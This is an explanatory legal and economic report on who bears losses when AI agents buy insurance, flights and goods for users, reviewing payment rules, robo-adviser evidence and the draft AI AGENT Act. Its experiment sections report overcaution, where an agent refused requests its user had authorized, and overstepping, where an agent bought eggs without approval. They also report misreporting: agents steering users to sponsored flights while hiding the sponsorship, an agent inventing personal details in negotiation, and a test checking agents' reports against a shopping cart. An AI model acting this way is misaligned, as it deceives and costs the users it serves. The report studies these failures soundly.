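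JPMorgan Chase blocks purchases by AI agents whose users have given them a card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents already shop with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The payment company Stripe gets purchases through by issuing a one-time virtual card, but merchants complain that these cards cost them more to accept.

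Kiplinger reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) reports that the company is also developing a system to check a purchase against the customer's preferences and limits before an agent pays. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet carry the protections of the customer's American Express card, subject to the card's terms, according to Apetrei's *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (2026). The company is less accepting of agents it can't identify, and warned customers in late November that agents using their login details might stop working.

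Card networks took a similar approach when the industry introduced chip cards, making whichever side had not adopted the technology pay for certain losses from counterfeit cards. Wagman cites this as proof that private rules can put a loss on the party able to prevent it. Chip technology gave the networks a simple test of who was at fault, but deciding whether an AI agent misread a vague instruction is much harder. Wagman also concedes that each company writing the new payment standards would rather someone else paid.

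### Insurance for an AI agent's mistakes

Many liability policies for human brokers predate AI agents and don't mention AI, so payment of a claim would depend on whether the insurer accepts that the broker's own professional work caused the loss.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies, while others see an opportunity in covering it. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional liability and other policies that would rule out claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies in January 2026. By contrast, the startup Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected.

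Clients could be worse off, even with a licensed broker involved, if the broker's insurer excludes AI errors. A client whose broker let an AI agent choose the wrong policy could win a lawsuit and still collect very little.

More insurance for agent providers would not necessarily help either. Liability insurance pays what the insured company legally owes. If a court enforced a $240 limit in the provider's terms, the homeowner would get $240 even if the provider had $10 million of cover.

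### What the homeowner could get back

The homeowner in the insurance example paid $1,380 by credit card and is $150,000 short of the cost of rebuilding. A US card dispute could return at most the $1,380, which is less than 1% of the shortfall.

Even a refund is unlikely, because the insurer supplied the policy that the AI agent ordered. The homeowner would also probably discover the problem too late. A cardholder normally has 60 days from the first statement showing a charge to report a billing error, but a house may burn down years after its owner buys insurance. A refund could also cost the homeowner the $250,000 that the policy does pay, as could undoing the purchase under UETA.

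Payment protections work reasonably well when the buyer stands to lose roughly the purchase price, as with a $30 shirt, but badly for insurance, investments and other products where a wrong choice can cost far more than the price. These are the products for which people have traditionally used brokers and advisers.

### Why providers write these terms

Greenwood calls the AI companies' terms ordinary risk management, and thinks the companies reasonably worry that they couldn't afford full liability as legal agents. A general assistant may write a poem for one user and buy insurance for the next, at the same monthly price. Suppose one user in 500 lost $150,000 each year because of its mistakes. Full compensation would average $300 per user per year, more than the $240 from a $20 monthly subscription.

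This is a good argument against unlimited liability for everything a general assistant does. It is weaker when applied to a provider that offers to buy insurance and could charge for the extra risk, as brokers do through their commissions.

The main objection to the current terms is that users can't bargain over them. A law firm can insist that its software supplier act as its agent, and can switch suppliers if the supplier refuses. A homeowner has to accept the standard terms, and in April none of the four products that Greenwood reviewed offered better ones, even on a more expensive plan.

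Greenwood hopes that providers will compete by selling a premium service with defined duties. That could work for businesses with lawyers to read the contracts. Ordinary users might not pay extra, because they would do so only if they expected a costly mistake and understood that the cheaper service leaves them to pay for it. For this reason, some laws prevent companies from contracting out of certain duties, but these laws help only if the provider owes the duty in the first place.

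## Experiments: how AI agents behave in the broker's place

In the insurance example, the homeowner could not tell whether the AI agent had compared the offers badly or favored an insurer that paid its provider. In an experiment, researchers can distinguish the two because they write the agent's hidden instructions and know which offer was better.

A better model may fix an AI agent's bad choices when the agent has no reason to favor any seller, because those are failures of skill. It may not fix bad choices caused by a provider's instructions to favor a seller, which are failures of loyalty, and it could even follow those instructions more effectively. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the exact error rates matter less than the causes of the errors.

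### Picking the best offer

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. In some tests, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. When it was 1% cheaper, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time, and one running on GPT-4o missed it 25% of the time. The newer GPT-4.1 missed small price differences about 9% of the time, but when one product's customer rating was 0.1 stars higher, it missed that product in about 15% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher-rated product in 28.7% of trials.

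These mistakes would cost most shoppers very little, and they became rarer as the differences grew. The newest models also made almost no errors when told to stay within a budget or buy a particular brand or color, in 50 trials for each task and product category. The mistakes seem to come from a lack of skill and to become rarer as models improve.

The agents also favored certain positions on the page. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 random versions of the shop for each of eight product categories, and fitted a standard model of choice in which the probability of picking product j is

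P(j) = e^U(j) / Σ e^U(k)

where U(j) adds up the effects of the product's price, rating, position and so on, and the sum runs over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to U. It was therefore e^1.224, or about 3.4, times as likely to pick a product there as an identical one directly below. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference, and the bias persisted when the agent received a plain list of data with no web page to look at.

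The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, but the official release favored the top. An agent provider that switches models could therefore change what its users buy without intending to. The shop was very simple, though, with no product pages and no information about what the user needed.

Matching a product to a person's needs is harder. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) gave models a user's request and five products, one of which the researchers treated as the right answer, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5 chose the right product for 59.4% of 1,292 requests about cars and 54.0% of 902 requests about laptops. Claude Opus did slightly better, at 62.5% and 58.5%. Both models were right more than 96% of the time on software.

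A much smaller model, Llama-8B, scored 56.9% on cars, almost as well as GPT-5. This suggests that a bigger model won't necessarily give more suitable advice. A ranking method used as a control found the expected answer 86.2% of the time, so the car requests were usually specific enough to identify it. But more than one car may suit a buyer, so some of the models' "wrong" answers could have been good advice.

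Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses as they search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. All the models tested strongly favored the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. An AI agent with this bias, if used to buy insurance, would tend to choose the insurer that replied first.

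### Seeing through a seller's claims

A broker is also supposed to notice when a seller exaggerates. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested three commercial models on skincare, which buyers can't easily judge before they use it. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A competitor could overcome this advantage with a rating less than 0.1 stars higher, or with authoritative-sounding marketing, including invented clinical evidence. Such marketing had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars.

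The benefit almost disappeared when every brand used the same tactics, but brands that did not use them got no recommendations. An honest company would therefore be under pressure to copy the others.

Sellers can also tailor their descriptions to AI buyers. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's AI agent data on competitors' sales and had it rewrite a product's description once. The product's market share rose significantly in 25% of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model.

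Cheong and colleagues call it "third-party capture" when an AI agent ends up serving the other side of a deal. The result resembles a broker taking a bribe, but the cause is mainly a lack of skill. The agent processes its user's instructions and the seller's text in much the same way and can give the seller's text too much weight. The provider earns nothing from this failure and has some reason to fix it, because users may leave if they discover that their agent is easily misled.

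### Recommending the sponsor's flight

Sponsorship is different because the provider profits from the bias. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel-booking assistant. Hidden instructions encouraged but did not require the assistant to favor airlines that paid the booking company a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the assistant had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar but much cheaper one. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

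Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and on average the models did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight, almost never disclosed that it was sponsored. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves, so a user who checked every fact in the recommendation would not have discovered the sponsorship.

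*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, running each test 100 times on each model. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average and the OpenAI models 53%, so the finding holds for a mostly different set of models.

The exact percentages are less reliable. Both teams used a language model to grade the answers, and Maier and colleagues found that the rate for the same 1,000 answers ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the grader. The graders agreed even less about whether an answer had concealed the sponsorship, so the 65% figure is only a rough guide.

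#### The instruction matters more than the money

In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of human advisers, an adviser's bias depends on how much more one seller pays than another, but AI agents seem to respond differently. Maier and colleagues ran 1,200 trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo, varying the commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by only a few percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that rate from about 10% to about 90%. Wu and colleagues also found that most models, including newer ones, responded less consistently to the commission than to the user's finances.

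This makes sense because the provider, not the model, receives the commission. Users would therefore learn little about how biased the advice is from seeing the size of the commission, and more from seeing the hidden instructions.

#### Telling an AI agent to be loyal

A provider might be able to make a disloyal AI agent loyal by changing its instructions. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it some of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A provider that wrote this instruction in good faith would have discovered the increase only by testing, and the model's developer would arguably share the blame.

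Greenwood tested a more detailed version of the same idea. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a contract setting out its duties and a file with the user's limits and preferences, and ran it through 47 scenarios. A language model judged that GPT-4o mini behaved as a fiduciary should in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In the failures Greenwood highlights, GPT-4o mini refused requests the user had authorized. These refusals are inconvenient for users but aren't disloyal, and a newer model would probably make fewer of them.

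The result is weak evidence of loyalty, because only three of the 47 scenarios tested whether a payment from a seller would influence the agent. GPT-4o mini passed all three, but a model that gave in to such payments half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. The scenarios also assume that the provider wants its agent to be loyal.

Users can try to protect themselves by adding a short request to their message. Maier and colleagues tested one that asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53% to zero on the OpenAI models. They credit the table, but the request also told the assistant to choose by price. On the open-weight models, a request to choose by price without a table reduced the rate to 2.4%.

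Choosing by price works for two similar flights, but in the insurance example the cheaper policy was inadequate, so the homeowner would also have to specify how much cover to buy.

### Bias without a sponsor

Some AI agents favor expensive products or their own maker's products even when nobody tells them to. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), 13 agents with access to personal information, such as the user's email inbox, chose flights, health insurance and graduate programs in 325,000 experiments. Eight models systematically chose more expensive options for users who seemed wealthier, even though the requests were identical. Some did so even when the user explicitly asked for the cheapest option.

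An AI agent that is clearly told to find the cheapest flight and buys a more expensive one has disobeyed its user. Showing a wealthy client better hotels is different, because a human travel agent might do that too, and the client might be grateful.

AI agents that write software can favor their own developers. According to *The Quiet Bundling*, when Anthropic's coding agent was free to choose which company's AI tools to build into a program, it picked Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's agent picked OpenAI's almost every time. When told that the competitor's product was better, OpenAI's agent mostly switched, but Anthropic's did not.

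These results are hard to classify as failures of skill or loyalty. The bias may be an accident of training, for example because a model has seen more examples of its own developer's tools. But a company that learns of a bias it profits from and doesn't correct it is more than careless. Liability could depend on whether the provider tested for the bias and what it did with the results, so that a court would not have to decide what the model "intended".

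### Whether people notice

A biased recommendation does less harm if the user sees through it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether users do, with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each chose a book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

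| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

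The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. People who noticed no bias, the large majority, scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although most of those who did could then identify a promoted book.

The chatbots rarely made false claims. They wrote enthusiastically about the sponsored books and added warnings or dull descriptions to the others. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot criticized the others, though this doesn't prove that the criticism caused the choice.

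The result for the labels matters most for the law, because disclosure helps only if customers discount the advice. Participants who saw the warning and the labels barely discounted the advice, and the reduction from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. A rule that required only labels might therefore protect users very little.

In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been relatively reluctant to recommend an expensive sponsored flight. The instructions in the book experiment were much firmer, and a sponsored book was not a worse deal than any other. A model's reluctance may offer users little protection against a provider that is determined to steer them.

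It isn't clear that the readers lost anything. They were not spending their own money, and when the researchers offered them $1 in place of the book, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep the book. After the researchers explained the steering, the share who kept their books fell by about five percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots. People might choose an insurance policy more carefully than a free book, but they would also find the policy harder to judge.

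### Bargaining for both sides

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then negotiated in a chat channel without consulting anyone. The employees exchanged the goods from only one version of the market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

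The researchers also ran three simulated versions of the same market. In two of the four runs, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was more than 12% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

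The employees did not seem to notice the difference. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

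Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about model size and negotiating ability. Other researchers have found that the user's instructions do affect the outcome, so whether instructions matter remains an open question. Project Deal was also a friendly market of volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and a car dealer's software would probably bargain harder than the agents did there.

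Better models won't fix this lack of skill for everyone, because a negotiator's advantage depends on the other side being weaker. If a provider gives its cheapest plan a smaller model, users on that plan may pay more for what they buy and never find out. Supplying a weaker model isn't necessarily negligent, just as a client can't sue a broker merely because a better one was available. But a provider that advertised expert negotiation and supplied a weak model would be harder to defend.

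Project Deal also had failures that a short conversation with the user would have prevented. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. Another invented personal details, including a recent move to a new home, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog. This was harmless among coworkers, but if an agent invented facts about a house it was selling, the buyer might sue the owner for misrepresentation.

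An agent can also reveal too much. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) argues that sellers can infer what people have told their AI agents about themselves from how the agents behave. A seller that can tell how much a buyer is willing to pay has less reason to offer a discount. Human brokers have a duty not to disclose such information.

### Stopping a bad purchase

A human broker can refuse to go ahead with a harmful deal. Wu and colleagues tested whether AI models would refuse to recommend harmful loans when a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. Hidden instructions told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, but only if doing so was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the loans in 1% of trials or fewer, while every other model tested suggested them in more than 60%.

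In Maier and colleagues' version, the two OpenAI models mentioned the lenders or their loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did in 958 of 1,000. These figures come from a keyword search, which would also count an answer that warned against the loans. Maier and colleagues estimate that such answers inflated the results by less than 2%, but they checked only 30 answers, too few to be sure.

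Claude's result suggests that developers can train a model to refuse a harmful promotion. But a user can't count on this, because the provider chooses the model and could pick one that refuses less often.

Another approach is to let separate software stop a purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studies a shopping agent instructed to complete the purchase and not to bother the user unless truly necessary. A second, cheaper model receives only the user's stated concern and the product information. If these aren't enough to justify buying, the system makes the agent ask the user for confirmation. The agent's instructions can't influence the second model's decision because it never receives them. A brokerage does something similar when an employee who earns no commission must approve unusual sales.

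The user also needs an honest account of what the agent did. *AgentDecept* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must move every item rated below 4.2 stars from an Amazon cart to a wish list, including a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. The agent can move the umbrella or admit that it left it in the cart, and the researchers check its report against the cart's contents. A court could check an agent's account of an insurance purchase in the same way if the provider kept a record of the policies the agent had compared.

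### From test results to real losses

These experiments can't establish how much money AI agents cost their users. In Maier and colleagues' test, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the cheaper one $500 to $700, a difference of about $750. If the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and every user bought it, users would lose an average of about $350 per booking. But many providers may not instruct their agents to promote sponsored flights, and some users would notice the price. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns more generally against using a model's choice of product to measure what a person gained or lost.

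The setting is also artificial. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on AI shopping sends questions written by researchers directly to a model, not through the apps that consumers use. Those apps add their own instructions, search tools and safeguards, which could make the advice better or worse. None of these researchers gave human brokers the same tasks, so the error rates alone don't show whether a user would have done better with a person.

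Small experiments are particularly likely to miss rare disasters. A test with 100 trials would miss a mistake that affects one user in 500 about 82% of the time. Yet if each mistake cost $150,000, the average loss would be $300 per user, almost as large as in the flight example, where nearly half the recommendations were bad.

Legal deterrence is even harder to study this way. Researchers can tell a model that it will be liable for bad advice, but that only measures how the model responds to a sentence in its instructions. Liability is meant to influence the company that writes those instructions, chooses the model and decides how much testing to pay for. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare providers that face different rules, as Bhattacharya and colleagues did with annuity sellers on either side of a state border.

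## Observation of AI agents in use: which checks survive

Robo-advisers have managed ordinary people's savings for more than a decade, the longest record of software doing an adviser's job. Most follow fixed formulas, so they offer little evidence about how a language model might misread an instruction. They are more useful for seeing which checks firms keep once software makes the recommendations.

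### A portfolio tool in India

D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a free tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. The tool loads a client's stocks, uses three years of daily prices to estimate their risks and returns, and proposes a better-balanced portfolio, which can include up to 15 additional heavily traded stocks. The client can then place all the trades with one click or ignore the advice.

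D'Acunto and two other economists compared clients' portfolios before and after the clients first used the tool. In their 2018 draft, clients who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Clients who had already held more than ten stocks traded more and paid more in fees, but their average returns did not improve.

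The tool also weakened some bad habits. Investors tend to sell stocks that have risen and hold on to those that have fallen. The economists measured this tendency as

gains sold / all gains − losses sold / all losses

The difference was about 2 percentage points before clients used the tool, and it fell by about 0.6 points, or 30%.

People who try a new tool may have been about to change their habits anyway. To address this, D'Acunto and colleagues used phone records from the brokerage, whose human advisers had called clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who used it during the call with clients who missed a call on the same day. Most of the results were similar. The comparison is still imperfect because it leaves out clients who answered and declined, and those who accepted may have been unusually open to advice.

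The tool gave inexperienced clients a check on diversification that many of them badly needed. But the brokerage still had a conflict of interest, because it earned fees on the extra trades. Those fees rose by an average of 155 rupees a month, or about 15%, even though nobody had programmed the tool to favor the brokerage.

### Where the human adviser stayed

Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments before joining Vanguard's robo-adviser between 2015 and 2017. The software trades automatically, but only after a human adviser has explained the plan and the client has accepted it.

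The share of clients' money in index funds rose from 46% to 81%, and the share in cash fell from 19% to 2%. Clients' return per unit of risk improved by about 16%, mostly because they took less risk. Average fund fees fell from 0.23% to 0.10% a year, but Vanguard charged up to 0.30% for the advice. At those rates, a client with the median portfolio of $407,652 went from paying about $940 a year to about $1,630. Rossi and Utkus estimate that clients also saved six hours of work a year, worth about $450. They call their results descriptive because the clients chose to sign up.

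*Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) examines what human advisers add at a large US robo-adviser. The company had assigned clients to human advisers according to workload, which was close to random. The choice of adviser made no significant difference to clients' portfolios or returns, but it did affect whether they stayed, especially when markets fell. The advisers who kept the most clients met with them more often in normal times, while the others became more active only after losses.

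Greig and colleagues estimate that having one of the better advisers was worth as much to a client as an extra 0.3% return each year. That figure comes from a model of why clients stay with the firm, which profits when they do. Because the study compares advisers with one another, it can't show what would happen to clients without one. But it suggests that software had taken over choosing investments at this firm, leaving human advisers mainly to explain and reassure.

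Some robo-adviser clients never had a human check to lose. *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) found that when a major US robo-adviser lowered its minimum account size, more middle-class investors joined, but poor people did not. The new clients benefited moderately.

### What examiners found

The SEC can inspect registered robo-advisers without waiting for a complaint. Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) summarizes one round of these inspections. Nearly all the inspected firms received a deficiency letter, which identifies what a firm needs to fix.

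Many firms had not tested whether their software's advice matched clients' goals. Some based recommendations on clients' answers to only a few questions. Many gave incomplete or inaccurate information about conflicts of interest, fees or other practices, and more than half limited their liability with contract terms that might be inconsistent with their fiduciary duties. Firms that rented software from another company often had no procedures for assessing that company's practices. An agent provider that builds on someone else's model could easily make the same mistake.

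The examiners also found good practices. Most firms limited who could change the code, and some tested their algorithms at least every three months. Firms with adequate compliance programs received no criticism of how they managed portfolios.

Dechert thinks some of the SEC's expectations are unrealistic because they require compliance staff, investment managers and programmers to work together more closely than is practical yet. A deficiency letter doesn't mean that clients lost money. Still, the inspections show that a legal duty does not guarantee that a firm will test its software. They also let the SEC find out when a firm hasn't done so, and few regulators have a way to do that for a general-purpose AI agent.

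### AI agents at the checkout

More than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose on Black Friday in 2026, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total payments over the same period a year earlier, 2,000 times as much.

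Use is growing quickly from this tiny base. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-detection company Forter, reports 197 times as many agent orders on Forter's network as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy Accenture Song, thinks agents could make 10% of US Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases next year, up from less than 1% (Lichtenberg, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, 2026).

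Only 20% of the agent orders that Forter saw in the week of November 23 used a commerce protocol, a standard way for agents and shops to exchange orders. The rest probably went through ordinary checkout pages, without a signed mandate. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

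Conflicts of interest are also appearing. Landymore reports that Meta's Muse is free to use and that Meta hopes to cover its costs with fees on the purchases its agents make. If some shops pay more than others, Meta will have a reason to favor them.

Adoni reports that in recent trading contests with real money, most of the leading AI models lost money and traded too much, and their decisions varied widely even when they had the same instructions. Many human traders lose money too, so these results don't show that customers would have done better on their own.

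Brokers have kept some of their own controls, such as fraud detection. Someone who leaves a human adviser for an agent loses a suitability check, but a Robinhood customer who already chose their own trades does not, because Robinhood was not choosing investments for them. Human approval of each trade may not last as a safeguard. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that human review is unrealistic at the speed these agents work. She and her colleagues are considering emergency shutoffs instead.

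### The $31 eggs and the mistakes nobody reports

In the best-known shopping mistake, which the journalist Geoffrey Fowler reported in 2025, an AI agent bought a dozen eggs without his approval. They cost $31.43, including taxes and fees. Riedl and Desai use the case as an example of an agent exceeding its user's wishes. A confirmation screen would have stopped the purchase.

Incidents like this are a poor guide to how often AI agents fail. Journalists are more likely to write about an agent that buys very expensive eggs than one that delivers groceries as ordered, which makes agents look worse than they are. But people report only the mistakes they notice. The homeowner in the insurance example might not discover the inadequate policy for years, and a traveler whose agent picked a sponsored flight might never find out.

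Riedl and Desai's examples reflect this. Their cases of software exceeding its authority include two real ones, the eggs and the Air Canada chatbot. They had to invent a purchase to illustrate an agent that favors a seller because of a deal with the agent's provider. We know of a real case of hidden bias among robo-advisers because the SEC investigated Schwab.

AI agents have no equivalent of BrokerCheck, where anyone can look up the customer disputes that FINRA's rules require advisers to report. As a result, no systematic public record exists of what AI agents' mistakes cost. Stripe's and Forter's holiday figures count orders rather than mistakes. Banks and regulators may receive complaints, but a customer disputing a charge may not mention that an AI agent made the purchase, and the bank may have no way to tell.

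The losses from shopping are probably still small. If Stripe's agent orders were the same average size as Forter's, $20 million would be about 92,000 orders. If one in 500 were wrong, which is only a guess, there would have been about 180 bad purchases over the weekend, worth $40,000 in total. In insurance or investments, one mistake could cost more than all of these combined.

### Deposits without a visible broker

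A less obvious check could disappear when AI agents move money between banks. Deposit brokers place clients' savings with banks, often those that pay the most interest. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, normally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Savers below that limit have little reason to care whether the bank is safe, so a bank in trouble can raise money quickly by offering brokers a high rate. If the bank fails, the insurance fund bears the loss, and the surviving banks may have to pay higher premiums.

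US law addresses this risk by restricting banks rather than brokers. Well-capitalized banks can accept brokered deposits, adequately capitalized banks need the FDIC's permission, and weaker banks cannot accept them. These rules depend on banks knowing which deposits come from brokers. They usually do, because a broker pools its clients' money in an account that the bank can recognize.

Suppose 10,000 people each have $30,000 in savings. If they use a broker, a bank might see one brokered account containing $300 million. If each person instead asks an AI agent to find the best rate, the agent can move the money through accounts in the customers' own names, and the bank sees 10,000 ordinary savers. It may be able to tell that they have connected an outside service, but that service could be a budgeting app. Neither the bank nor its regulator would know that the bank could be relying on $300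 million that will leave as soon as another bank offers a better rate.

Even if a bank identified the agents, it might not have to treat the money as brokered, because the legal definition excludes an agent whose primary purpose is not placing deposits. A general-purpose assistant could qualify for that exception.

The customers would earn more interest, and insurance would protect most of them if the bank failed. The cost would fall mainly on the insurance fund and other banks, which have no contract with the agent provider. In the home insurance example, by contrast, the user bears the loss.

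AI agents could also make bank withdrawals faster. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers rushed to withdraw about $100 billion in two days, after venture capital funds advised the startups they backed to move their money. Thousands of AI agents running on one model might react alike to bad news, or all move deposits out of a healthy bank for a slightly higher rate. The trading contests give some reason to doubt that agents on different models would act alike. This danger is still a prediction, and it depends on many more people letting software manage their savings.

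### Banks and shops as checkers

A bank that can't tell what an outside agent is doing can refuse to deal with it. JPMorgan Chase already does, and American Express has warned that it might. In November, TechCrunch reported that more banks were telling customers who use AI agents that the bank won't help them if something goes wrong, even if hackers get in.

Banks have reason to be cautious, because an agent with a customer's password can look like the customer. SEC examiners had a similar concern about robo-advisers. According to Dechert, the examiners criticized firms that had no procedures for considering whether they could access clients' passwords and PINs, since that access could put clients' assets at risk.

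Banks are therefore taking over part of the role that human brokers filled when they dealt with banks under a known name and licence. They can limit what an agent spends, require it to identify itself or ask the customer to confirm a payment. KSL reports that Visa is building spending limits and approval controls into its payment systems for AI agents.

These checks are designed to establish who is paying and whether they agreed to pay. A bank has much less reason to ask whether the customer is buying the right product, so it would probably approve the payment for the homeowner's insurance. A company can also benefit from blocking agents. Amazon, for example, competes with some of the agents it blocks.

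### What users expect

Many people let AI help them shop but don't trust it to pay for them. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. KSL reports the same 23% figure for US consumers, citing a Visa survey.

These surveys measure trust, not what people think an AI agent owes them. A user might expect the best available deal, an honest account of commissions, or compensation for a mistake, and a question about trust does not distinguish between these. Evidence from investors comes a little closer to showing what people expect. According to D'Acunto and colleagues, a 2015 survey by the investment company BlackRock found that people chose robo-advisers partly because they didn't want anyone to push them into products they didn't need. They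 seem to have expected something like loyalty, though the survey did not establish whether they thought the law guaranteed it.

Users who keep control of the payment can stop a $31 purchase of eggs. They are less likely to catch a biased recommendation, as the experiment with sponsored books found. Before the homeowner sees a button to approve the $1,380 policy, the AI agent may have left out the policy that would have paid to rebuild the house.

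## Proposed rules for assigning responsibility

Because users can't object to a policy that an AI agent never showed them, most proposals for new rules put duties on the companies behind the software instead of relying on users to catch its mistakes. The homeowner in the insurance example, who is $150,000 short, is a good test case because several of these proposals would punish the agent provider without paying the homeowner anything.

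### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026. Much of it is about competition. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let people use an AI agent of their choice, and could not give their own agents better access. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces this idea to the rules that let Americans keep their phone numbers when they change carriers.

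The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would require a provider to register with the FTC before its AI agent can use a platform's interface. The FTC may let providers register by certifying themselves, and it or an independent certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC can remove a provider whose AI agent breaks its duties, much as a regulator can revoke a broker's licence. But the draft does not require professional training or liability insurance.

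The duties are close to those of a human broker, and Senator Mark Warner's office describes the required conduct as "fiduciary-like" in *AI AGENT Act*. An AI agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, act with the care and skill of a prudent person, and avoid any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user. It can use personal data only for the task, and it can't hand the job to another company's AI without the user's specific permission.

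In theory, this restores the check on suitability. A $250,000 policy for a house that costs $400,000 to rebuild goes against the homeowner's directions, and the homeowner would not have to find out whether the AI agent misjudged the cost or favored the insurer that paid commission.

The loyalty duty is less carefully worded. It forbids conduct that will "benefit the custodial user agent" at the user's expense, but "custodial user agent" is the draft's term for the software, and the $140 commission goes to the software's provider. A court would probably read the clause to include the provider, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a word.

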